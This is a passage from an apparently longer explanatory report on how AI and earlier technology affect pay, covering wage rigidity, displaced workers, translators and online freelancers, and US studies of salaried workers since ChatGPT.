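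Raises responded slowly to the inflation of 2021–2024. Most American firms give most of their staff the same annual raise, and before the pandemic the most common figure was 3 percent. Most firms barely changed their usual raise, even though prices at one point rose 9 percent in a year. Hurst and colleagues found that 43 percent of the people who stayed with one employer through those four years ended up with lower real pay, by 9 percent on average. Among workers aged 50 and over, the share was about 55 percent.

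This happened across the whole economy and had nothing to do with automation. Hurst and colleagues also expect that firms would have increased their usual raises if high inflation had lasted, as many did in the 1970s. So ten years of 2 percent raises with 4 percent inflation is unlikely for the workforce as a whole, though easier to imagine in an occupation that employers need less than they used to.

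Many workers escaped the loss in 2021–2024 by getting a better offer. The pay of people who changed employers rose almost as fast as prices, and more of those who stayed got an extra raise outside the annual round. *A Theory of How Workers Keep Up With Inflation* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this as the normal response when salaries lag behind prices. That response depends on other employers wanting the same skills. If software reduces demand for an occupation everywhere, outside offers become scarce just when people need them, and workers get only the annual raise.

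Employers can also cut bonuses, but most workers' bonuses are small. They make up about 3 percent of annual earnings for a worker in the middle of the pay scale, 10 percent at the 95th percentile and 16 percent at the 99th. Bonuses also vary almost randomly from year to year, and Grigsby and colleagues found that firms hardly changed them in the Great Recession. An employer can cancel a bonus only once, but can lower real pay every year by giving raises below inflation.

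### Hiring falls first

Employers rarely seem to make up for this by offering less to new hires, even though new hires have no old salary to compare with. Hazell and Taska (2023), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, compared successive American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 for the same job title at the same workplace. The advertised pay changed only about once every five or six quarters, and when it changed, it was four times as likely to rise as to fall. It did not fall when unemployment in the state rose.

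Hazell and Taska's sample covers under 1 percent of US vacancies, because few advertisements give an exact wage, and people may settle for less than the advertised pay. Azar and colleagues found lower pay for new positions in the occupations most exposed to AI. But if advertised pay is generally as slow to fall as Hazell and Taska find, employers who need fewer people can adjust little except the number they hire.

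Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts. Eight leave each year, and it normally hires eight to replace them. Software now lets it manage with five fewer people each year, so it hires three. It cuts no one's pay and dismisses no one, and its staff shrinks by only 5 percent, but graduates who want to become analysts have over 60 percent fewer openings. If other firms do the same, existing analysts have fewer jobs to move to, so perhaps only five leave, and the firm hires no one. If it wants to shrink faster than people leave, it has to dismiss some.

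This is why researchers look for the first effects of AI among young workers. For years, an existing employee at such a firm may notice only small raises.

### What displaced workers lose

For people who do lose an established job, pay falls suddenly. The classic estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which followed Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at the same employer. Those who left distressed firms were still losing about 25 percent of their earlier earnings years later. Their earnings had begun to slip before they lost the job, and the losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms.

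These were long-serving workers in a state with many declining industries in the early 1980s, so 25 percent is probably too high for the average dismissal. Giving Compass describes a later study with unusually accurate data, in which earnings were about 16 percent lower five years after the job loss. Fewer hours explained 45 percent of this drop and lower hourly pay the other 55 percent, so hourly pay was only about 9 percent lower.

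Firms close and shrink for many reasons besides technology. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimated how much technology contributes to displaced workers' earnings losses. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly employers in each occupation added computer and software skills to their requirements between 2007 and 2017, then compared the results with a government survey of displaced workers. People who lost jobs in the fastest-changing occupations had the largest earnings losses.

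Braxton and Taska attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. If that share applied to the 16 percent loss, technology would account for about 7 points of it. Technology adds to the loss because people can often keep doing a job the way they have for years, but a new employer wants the new skills. People without them move to an occupation where their old skills are still useful but pay less. According to *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, the researchers' own summary, the people who left the fastest-changing occupations drive the result. The economist Bana similarly found that the difficulties of vulnerable displaced workers have more to do with their skills than with their former industry.

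The 45 percent figure measures new demands on workers, not tasks that machines took over. The figure is relevant because partial automation usually does both, but it doesn't distinguish an accountant who has nothing left to do from one who never learned the new system.

### Incumbents and the occupation average

An occupation's average pay can hide most of what happens to the people in it. In the earlier example, the average rose when 30 lower-paid radiologists lost their jobs, although nobody got a raise. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) measured this distortion in the United States in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They linked Social Security earnings records for 1978 to 2016 with surveys that asked people's occupations, so they could follow the same people as they changed employers and occupations.

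They measured technology by matching patents to each occupation's tasks, much as Liu and colleagues did, but first sorted the tasks into routine and non-routine. They treated an invention as labour-saving for an occupation if the patent's text resembled its routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting, meaning that it helps people do the work, if the text resembled its non-routine tasks. For example, an automatic payment system for car parks saves the labour of attendants, and a system for estimating construction costs helps architects.

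The table shows what happens when the exposure of an occupation within an industry rises from the median to the 90th percentile.

| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay of everyone in the occupation, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of incumbents, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1.0% to −1.7% |
| Earnings of new entrants, compared with earlier earnings of similar incumbents | no clear effect | +2.4% to +4.1% |

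Measured by average pay in the same occupations, the five-year loss from labour-saving technology is only 0.4 percent, less than a fifth of what incumbents lost.

The loss of 2 or 3 percent is spread very unevenly. Exposure raised the chance of a damaging job loss within five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. Workers who had such a job loss earned about 60 percent less over those years than before. Roughly half of the total loss therefore fell on about one worker in ninety. Kogan and colleagues could not see who had been dismissed, so they counted everyone who changed employer and whose earnings growth was in the bottom fifth. The losses in this group are large partly because low earnings growth is part of the definition.

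The losses from labour-saving technology were about the same for young and old, for better and worse paid, and for people with and without degrees. Labour-augmenting technology raised an occupation's total pay, but workers in the top 5 percent of their occupation by pay lost 4.6 percent, probably because their extra pay had come from mastering methods that the new tools replaced. Workers under 35 and those in the lower-paid half of their occupation lost nothing on average.

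These are averages over thousands of patents, and pay in a single occupation can fall much more. After inventors took out many patents in the 1990s for processing orders automatically, the hourly pay of order clerks fell by about 20 percent relative to other clerical workers. The estimated effects are also probably smaller than the real ones, because patents show when a technology was invented, not when firms installed it.

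European studies find that the loss is shared differently. Kogan and colleagues cite one by Dauth and colleagues in which robots raised the earnings of existing workers and lowered those of new entrants. In an earlier draft, Kogan and colleagues suggest that different labour market institutions may explain the contrast. That seems reasonable, because where dismissing people is difficult, an employer has more reason to keep and retrain existing staff and stop hiring.

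### Where displaced workers go next

People who leave an automated occupation lower pay in the occupations they enter. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims handlers lose jobs that paid $80,000, and all 200 move into an occupation that employs 2,000 people at $60,000, increasing its workforce by 10 percent. If the elasticity of demand for these workers is 2, pay must fall by about 4.7 percent, to $57,200, for employers to hire everyone.

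Each former claims handler loses $22,800 a year, and the 200 together lose about $4.6 million. The 2,000 people who were already in the second occupation, whose work the software did not automate, lose only $2,800 each, but together they lose about $5.6 million, more than half of the total.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. Some of the 2,000 will move on to a third occupation, spreading the loss more widely and making it smaller for each person. The claims handlers also lose less than they would if no other occupation hired them. The ripple is larger when nearby occupations are in trouble too, as in the projections for German machine operators. Ripple effects also make automation's effect on pay harder to measure. A study that used the second occupation as its unaffected comparison group would underestimate the claims handlers' loss, because pay there has fallen as well.

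New technology also raises pay for many people who work alongside those who lose. Kogan and colleagues found that when an industry's overall exposure to new technology was one standard deviation higher, its workers earned about 2.5 percent more over five years, apart from any effect on their own tasks. The likely reason is that the industry became more productive and needed more people. This gain can't simply be subtracted from the incumbents' losses, because the two are measured on different scales.

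Some of the loss doesn't show up as lower pay, because it consists of better jobs that workers never got. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, report that American workers' chances of moving into a better-paid occupation have fallen sharply since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. Clerical and administrative staff may have the fewest ways out of AI-exposed work. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an estimate that 6.1 million US workers, about 4 percent of those studied, are in occupations with high exposure and little capacity to adjust.

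### Students choose something else

People who have not yet trained can avoid the loss by choosing another subject, and in computing many seem to be doing so. *Fewer students choose computer science* (Independent on Saturday) reports that computer science enrollment at four-year US colleges fell by 8.1 percent in autumn 2025, the largest one-year drop for any major since at least 2020. The subject fell from fourth to sixth place among undergraduate majors. In spring 2026, its undergraduate enrollment at four-year institutions was 8.4 percent lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

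Total US college enrolment grew by 1 percent in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects figures from nearly all US universities. Among the ten most popular majors, computer science students were the least likely to continue their studies, so computer science graduating classes could shrink sooner than you would expect from the number of new students.

AI explains only part of the fall in computing enrolment. Graduate enrolment fell by 14 percent, which Michigan Public (2026) links to visa restrictions and cancelled federal research money as well as to worries about AI. Some students have also moved to related majors. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025 and were still growing, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Many of these students will compete with computer science graduates for the same jobs, so the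 fall in computer science enrolment overstates the fall in the future supply of workers.

Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay, so the students are not reacting to a visible pay cut. They may have noticed that entry-level jobs are scarce, or they may be guessing about the future, as the engineering students studied by Ryoo and Rosen did.

Smaller graduating classes raise pay slowly. If each year's graduates make up 4 percent of an occupation, a class that is 8 percent smaller leaves the workforce about 0.3 percent smaller than it would have been. Ten such classes leave it about 3 percent smaller, which raises pay by less than 2 percent if the elasticity of demand for workers is 2. Pay would recover substantially only if student numbers fell much further. If they kept falling by 8 percent a year, classes would be about a third smaller after five years.

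Student numbers can also fall too far, as they did in the boom and bust cycle for engineers. Employers then run short of workers and pay jumps, with most of the gain going to graduates who arrive during the shortage. People who entered just before the slump can continue to earn less because of their timing. In an earlier draft, Kogan and colleagues mention French workers who started in information and communications technology right at the dot-com crash and whose wages fell far behind those in other sectors.

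Pay may never recover if the software keeps improving, as the power loom did. In computing, recovery will depend on whether there is still demand for programmers when the smaller classes graduate, from about 2029.

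## What has AI done to the pay of translators and other freelancers?

Employers rarely cut salaries, but freelancers agree a price for each job, so a client who thinks software has made the work easier can offer less next time or hire nobody. Freelancing is also easy to enter, because people almost anywhere can sign up on websites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com and bid for work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, counted two million people who bid on one such site between September 2021 and August 2023. Only about 7 percent of them bid both before and after ChatGPT came out.

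Changes in pay should therefore reach freelancers before employees. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Xiang Hui of Washington University told the university's business school (WashU Olin, 2023). Translators have felt these changes longest because passable translation software existed before ChatGPT.

### Correcting the machine's draft

Many translators get their work from agencies, which used to pay them to translate from scratch. Under an arrangement called machine translation post-editing, software writes a draft, and the translator checks it against the original, corrects the mistakes and improves the wording. Agencies expect this to be faster, so they pay less per word or, for subtitles, per minute of video.

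The cuts can be large. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a translator who subtitles television from English into Czech says a big agency paid $5 a minute for translation and $1.50 for post-editing. Another translator, of legal, financial and academic texts, says agencies cut their rates per word by about half. In China, written translation now commonly pays 150 to 200 yuan per thousand characters, down from 350 to 500, according to Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下* (2026), a report on four translators. That comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because the older figure is what high-end work paid in 2017. Since 2024, Chinese agencies have kept cutting the rate by 5 to 15 yuan at a time and have stopped paying for repeated text.

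Post-editing is now the most common way of working in China. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, reports from the country's 2026 translation industry survey that software plus a post-editor handles about 40 percent of tasks, and software alone nearly 30 percent. About 99 percent of professional translators work with AI in some way. The industry's output fell in 2025 while its workforce was growing by 0.9 percent a year, so output per person fell too. The output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so customers may be spending as much as before, but with different suppliers.

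### How much faster must a translator work?

Hourly pay is the rate per word times the number of words per hour. If the rate falls by a fraction d and speed rises by a fraction s, hourly pay becomes

(1 − d) × (1 + s)

of its old level. Suppose the rate falls 40 percent and the translator works 30 percent faster. Then 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, so hourly pay falls 22 percent. Pay stays the same only if s = d/(1 − d), which for a 40 percent cut is 0.67. The translator has to work 67 percent faster.

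| Cut in the rate per word | Extra speed needed to keep hourly pay | Hourly pay if the translator is 30% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | +17% |
| 23% | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 67% | −22% |
| 50% | 100% | −35% |
| 70% | 233% | −61% |

A translator who works 30 percent faster spends 23 percent less time on each word, so hourly pay stays the same if the per-word rate also falls by 23 percent. If an agency mistakes the gain in speed for the time saved and cuts the rate by 30 percent, hourly pay falls by 9 percent.

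*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on generative AI across many kinds of work. Productivity rose by about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. If translators gained as much as workers in the field experiments, they could offset rate cuts of 13 to 23 percent. Even the largest gain in the controlled trials would offset a cut of only about 38 percent, while translators describe cuts of 50 to 70 percent.

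Weekly income also depends on how many words there are to translate. A translator who earns 10 cents a word and does 500 words an hour makes $2,000 in a 40-hour week. At 6 cents and 650 words an hour, a 40-hour week brings in $1,560, but filling it takes 26,000 words instead of 20,000. If the agency sends only the usual 20,000, the translator finishes in about 31 hours and earns $1,200, a loss of 40 percent.

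Careful translators may gain little speed from machine translation. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine's text properly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". The lower rate pushes translators to check less carefully.

A translator who finds a faster method may not keep the benefit for long. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in various fields, concludes that once clients use the same tools, they base the price on the faster time. The software then sets a price ceiling, which the client recalculates for every job.

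### Who still does the work

According to the Financial Times, many experienced translators refuse post-editing, and less skilled people take their places. This looks like what happened to inventory clerks, except that good post-editing is hard, so translators' expertise is still useful. But clients who can't read the other language can't tell a thorough check from a quick one, and many won't pay more for a thorough one. Some companies now use machine translations unchecked.

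Repeated checking may also weaken the skill it requires. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers who depend on AI face a "compounding" loss, because lower pay leaves them less time to learn anything deeply, which lowers their market value further.

Some translators have done well by specialising. Huxiu reports that Anna, who founded a Chinese translation company, charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017. Her company now concentrates on medicine and can earn 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting for a direct client. Beginners can't easily do the same, because clients for such work want years of experience, and the cheap jobs that used to provide it now pay very little.

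### Translators in the United States since 2010

Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied what happened to American translators after Google Translate came out as a phone app in 2010. They compared 695 local labour markets with different levels of machine translation use. Other factors, such as a growing immigrant population, could both increase that use and affect translators' jobs. To address this, they also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the use of machine translation without otherwise affecting translators.

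Both methods linked greater use of Google Translate to lower translator employment. In *Lost in translation*, a summary of the work, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) report that machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign language skills in general. The comparison between areas probably understates the total loss, because translators often serve clients elsewhere, and a translator in a light-use area can lose a job when a client in a heavy-use area stops buying.

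National figures in the Financial Times fit this account. The number of US translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010 and then hardly grew. Their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time. The occupation's share of US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak, and typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures cover only employees, so the decline over about fifteen years has affected salaried translators as well as freelancers.

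Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Frey thought ChatGPT could add competition and lower wages, as Uber had for taxi drivers. Translators have fared worse than the drivers. Passengers bought many more rides after Uber arrived, but the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

### The first year after ChatGPT

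Four early studies used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers or fields that AI could affect with others on the same platform. They mostly cover 2023, so they reflect the effects of much weaker software than freelancers and clients have now.

- Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers on Upwork.
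- Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts for writing and coding, and compared them with posts for work that depends on manual skills.
- Liu, Xu and colleagues compared fields that match what ChatGPT can do with fields that don't.
- Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared translators and web developers with freelancers who design buildings.

In the table, the figures in italics follow from the other two in the row.

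| Study | Number of jobs | Pay per job | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues: exposed occupations | −2% | *−3%* | −5% |
| Demirci and colleagues: writing and coding | −21% | +6% (posted budgets) | *−16%* |
| Liu, Xu and colleagues: exposed fields | −20% | *−9%* | −27% |
| Qiao and colleagues: translators | −9% | *−23%* | −30% |
| Qiao and colleagues: web developers | +6% | *+56%* | +67% |

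Liu, Xu and colleagues themselves report falls of 22 and 32 percent, but those are logarithmic changes, which correspond to 20 and 27 percent.

Posts for writing work fell most, by 30 percent, compared with 21 percent for software and 10 percent for engineering, according to Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' breakdown of the fall that Demirci and colleagues found. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that posts for image work fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared.

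Findings on the number of jobs are much more consistent than findings on pay per job. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that clients' posted budgets rose by about 6 percent and the number of skills they asked for by 2 percent. This is probably because the simplest and cheapest jobs disappeared first, which raises the average.

The results for web developers need the most caution. Freelancers in this sample had no job in about four months out of five. The method uses the logarithm of earnings, in which going from no jobs to one counts as an enormous increase, so a small rise in the chance of finding work can look like a 67 percent rise in earnings. Demand for building designers, the comparison group, may also have been falling for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Relative to them, photographers gained about 24 percent more jobs, the largest rise of the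 13 fields studied, and it's hard to see why ChatGPT would have caused that. If demand for building designers was falling, the estimated gains for web developers are too large and the estimated losses for translators too small.

### Why the same software helped some and hurt others

Qiao and colleagues use a model to explain the contrast. In the model, AI does a growing share of the tasks in each job. This lowers workers' costs, so they can charge less and win more jobs, but it also leads some customers to use AI themselves. Workers gain from better AI up to an "inflection point" and lose from it afterwards.

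Suppose nine translators compete for work, each job takes $40 worth of their time, and no customer would pay more than $100. In the model, a job then sells for $46, which leaves a margin of $6. When AI does half the tasks, the cost falls to $20 and the highest price any customer would pay falls to $90. The price drops to $27, but each translator's margin rises to $7 and each gets a sixth more jobs. When AI later does 90 percent of the tasks, the cost is $4 and no customer would pay more than $50. The price is then $8.60, the margin is $4.60, and each translator has almost a quarter fewer jobs than before AI.

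In the model, customers leave faster and faster as AI improves, so no occupation can return to the happy phase. That assumption could fail if people find new uses for a service. The published version, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, still uses translation as its example of harm and web development as its example of benefit. But between early 2025 and early 2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by about 2 percentage points, the most of any category, while mobile development's share rose by slightly more.

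### What later studies find

The losses have grown since the first year. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tracks 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. In the most exposed category, which includes translation, contracts fell by 7.0 percent relative to unexposed work such as music production, and the gap was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters. The true loss is probably larger, because the sample excludes anyone who closed their account before March 2026.

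Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed fields, a freelancer's education, experience and past ratings came to predict demand less well, and price came to predict it better. By the last year, freelancers in the top half by strength of profile had lost about 10 percent more demand, relative to the bottom half, than in unexposed fields. The more expensive half had lost about 8 percent more than the cheaper half. Clients seem to expect AI to bring a weaker worker's output close to a stronger one's, so they hire the cheaper person. This evidence is limited because Siddiq and Zhang saw each freelancer's asking price only once, in March 2026, and did not measure what clients paid.

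Hui also noticed early on that high-quality freelancers were losing more than anyone else, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*. A good reputation on a platform now earns a smaller premium than it used to.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked at the buyers instead, using payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. All the firms in the sample had paid freelance platforms in early 2022, but more than half paid them nothing by the second quarter of 2025. The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by only 3 cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell.

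The 3-cent figure understates the cost of the replacement because it leaves out the time of the employees who now run the AI, as well as any engineers and servers. Stevens also chose firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some would have stopped anyway as their projects ended. The firms most reliant on freelancers were also spending unusually large amounts on them in late 2021, before ChatGPT.

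### Freelancers who work with AI

The most detailed evidence on gains is *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues), which OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026. Both companies have an interest in good news about AI and freelancing, and the paper presents its results as descriptive. It compares posts that ask for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output with other posts from the same category and month.

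| AI-related posts compared with others | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget for a fixed-price project | +52% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | +41% |
| Posted hourly rate | +1.5% |

AI-related jobs involve 41 percent more hours but pay hardly any more per hour. The extra hours are a real gain for freelancers who were short of work, but do little for those who already had a full week. If AI skills were scarce, clients would have to pay a higher rate, so these figures suggest that enough people can already do the work.

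Posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, while video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. In 43 of the 63 categories that Chin and colleagues checked, work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share and other work gained it. Something else must have mattered more in the other 20.

Demand rose for skilled people in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, but fell for novices in the same fields, according to research summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*.

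Many freelancers have tried to move to other kinds of work. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that those who kept relying on work exposed to AI lost 20.8 percent of their earnings. The loss was about $1,230 a year, or roughly 18 percent of GDP per person in the developing countries where most of them live. Those who moved towards programming, which paid 44 percent more per job, had no significant loss. But programming posts were falling too, and so many freelancers moved that bids per programming job rose by about 22 percent, compared with 9 percent in other exposed fields. Those who switched already tended to have better ratings and earn more per bid, so they might have done better even without switching.

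Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2026), in *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, found that freelancers exposed to AI generally moved into other fields and bid for more valuable contracts. Highly skilled freelancers, who have more to lose by leaving the field they know, did less of both.

### What else changed on the platforms

Clients also learn less about a freelancer from a tailored application now that AI can write one in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, and Siddiq and Zhang cite several studies in which tailored application letters lost value. This could explain part of the shift towards price, since clients who can't judge quality from a letter can still compare prices. But clients also came to give less weight to education and work history, which AI can't easily improve, and this suggests that they do think skill matters less.

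Posts and bids also measure work imperfectly. In its 2024 financial year, Freelancer.com had 1.1 million posts and over $130 million in payments, and the average completed job paid $335. That comes to about 390,000 paid jobs, or roughly one for every three posts. If AI made clients more or less likely to go through with a project, counts of posts would not show the change.

Translators' income has also fallen for reasons other than AI. Revenue at Anna's company halved in 2020, when the pandemic stopped conferences, and foreign firms later reduced their business in China.

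### How far this carries over to employees

Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* argues that freelance platforms often act as an early warning for the wider economy. The warning applies especially to work sold as separate tasks. A client on Upwork often buys a single task, such as an article or a logo, and can use software instead without disrupting anything else. Most employees do many tasks that depend on one another, so if software takes over some of them, the employer still needs someone to do the rest. In this respect, a legal translator who also knows which errors could cause a lawsuit is more like an employee than like someone who translates product descriptions.

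The platforms also connect clients with freelancers in countries with very different wages. When skill matters less, a client can switch to a cheaper bidder abroad the same day. A company with staff writers has to dismiss someone, hire abroad and reorganise the work to save as much, so it will often wait for people to leave.

Some of the work that freelancers lose may go to employees. A marketing manager who once paid a freelancer for a blog post can now draft it with ChatGPT as a small part of the job. In an earlier OpenAI report that Chin and colleagues cite, 43.5 percent of the work messages to ChatGPT that matched a particular occupation's tasks involved an occupation other than the user's own. The salaried translators in the US figures had no such protection, because the work that clients took over was most of their job.

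## What has AI done to the pay of salaried workers so far?

Salaries adjust slowly, so AI's effect on pay should take longer to appear for employees than for freelancers, and should appear first in what employers offer new hires. US studies of the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 disagree on whether pay has risen or fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. Relative to pay in other jobs, it has fallen by up to 11 percent, hardly changed, or risen by about 6 percent, depending on the study.

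### Fewer young people hired, at similar base pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by their AI exposure, as scored by Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

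The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the whole sample.

Real base pay followed nearly the same path in jobs more and less exposed to AI, at every age. Hiring fewer juniors raises average pay even if nobody's pay changes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Among new hires, starting pay had no clear link with exposure for young workers and rose slightly faster in more exposed jobs for older workers.

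Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares. Most workers' bonuses are too small for base pay data to miss a large cut in total pay, but the data could miss one for well-paid engineers and bankers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap among young workers. The strongest evidence that it did is that their employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percent lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. Where people mostly use AI to help them work, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

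Accounting for education weakens the evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment. In firms that ADP has covered since 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. After accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 5. Education may be a separate cause, for example if the pandemic damaged schooling. Or it may be part of how AI affects employment, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that young graduates bring to a job.

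Exposed jobs boomed for young workers in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020 compared with 2018–2019. They have since lost about 30 points, so the end of the boom accounts for less than half of the fall.

A large government survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 2.2 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from a 5.5 percent fall to a 1.1 percent rise. ADP's data show a 13.2 percent fall over the same years. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in the survey's population weights. The slowdown in hiring young people is probably real, but smaller nationwide than in ADP's client firms.

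### Lower pay in new positions

The study by Azar and colleagues that found fewer job moves in exposed occupations also reports the largest falls in pay. It covers information, finance, professional services and other office-heavy industries up to June 2026. It compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and year, adjusting for local conditions and how easily people can do each job from home.

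By 2026, advertised pay at the 90th percentile of exposure to AI had fallen by 8.7 percent relative to the 10th percentile, and starting pay by 10.8 percent. Starting pay fell by 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, while the 1.8 percent fall in senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Among people in junior positions, those over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties.

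This contradicts the payroll records, which show no such fall in starting pay. One reason may be that many of the starting salaries Azar and colleagues used are estimates. Revelio, the data supplier, predicts them from job advertisements, salaries people report on websites, visa applications and a government survey. Advertised pay is not an estimate, but only some advertisements state it. More began to state it in January 2023, when California and Washington started to require it, and these advertisements may differ from those that stated pay before. Comparing jobs in the same city and year removes part of this problem.

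The payroll comparison has the opposite weakness. It doesn't compare jobs within firms, so it could miss a fall in pay if exposed workers increasingly found jobs at firms that pay well. Employers probably offer less for exposed jobs, but the size of the cut is uncertain. Averaged over the years since ChatGPT's release, starting pay fell by 5.8 percent. The estimated fall was about 2.5 percent when Azar and colleagues weighted every group of jobs equally, rather than giving more weight to groups with more hiring.

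*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), an earlier version of the study, compared whole firms by how exposed their staff were to AI when ChatGPT appeared. Starting pay in exposed firms fell by 4.5 percent on average and by 7.7 percent in the most exposed fifth. Pay for senior positions held steady or rose. Both versions use data from the same company, so this is not independent support.

The earlier version also found that exposed firms began to fill junior and mid-level positions with less educated people. This may resemble the case of inventory clerks, whose pay fell when people with less training could do the job. But in the newer version, controlling for new workers' education hardly changes the estimate, and controlling for their experience changes it only a little. So most of the fall does not come from hiring people who would have earned less anyway.

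### What occupation averages show

Several studies use government figures for average or typical pay in each occupation. Azar and colleagues used the Labor Department's yearly survey of employers to check their main results. From 2022 to 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell 4.9 percent relative to pay in those at the 10th. The relative fall from 2022 to 2024 was 6.7 percent. They found no detectable change in employment.

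The estimated effect depends heavily on how the researchers weight occupations to make exposed and unexposed ones comparable. Their main method gives an average fall of 4.6 percent since 2023, another gives about 6.8 percent, and dropping the special weights gives about 1.3 percent.

Apollo, an investment firm, published a similar result in July 2026. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on an index of how much people use Anthropic's Claude for that occupation's tasks. Only 11 met this threshold, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*.

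Real wage growth in these occupations was 6.7 percentage points lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. The 6.7-point figure therefore seems to mean that pay ended up 6.7 percent lower than it would have been, not that every annual raise was 6.7 points smaller.

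Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Their data are consistent with this but don't include profits, so they can't show who got the gains. The results by income are weaker still. Apollo reports a 10.7 percent loss for the lowest-paid quarter and none for the highest-paid, but the data cover only 11 occupations, an average of fewer than three per income group. The 24.3 percent loss for service workers is based on 239 observations, and Edlich and Slok urge caution about it, as Smith (2026) reports in *The AI wage premium hit 62%*.

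The comparison group may also have done unusually well. Axios points out that electricians and construction workers are in demand to build data centres. If AI raises their pay, part of the gap comes from their gains rather than programmers' losses.

### Studies that found higher pay

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) used the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. It compared the half of occupations more exposed to these models with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose earlier pay had followed a similar path. Weekly earnings in the more exposed half rose by $89, in 2010 prices, and unemployment hardly changed.

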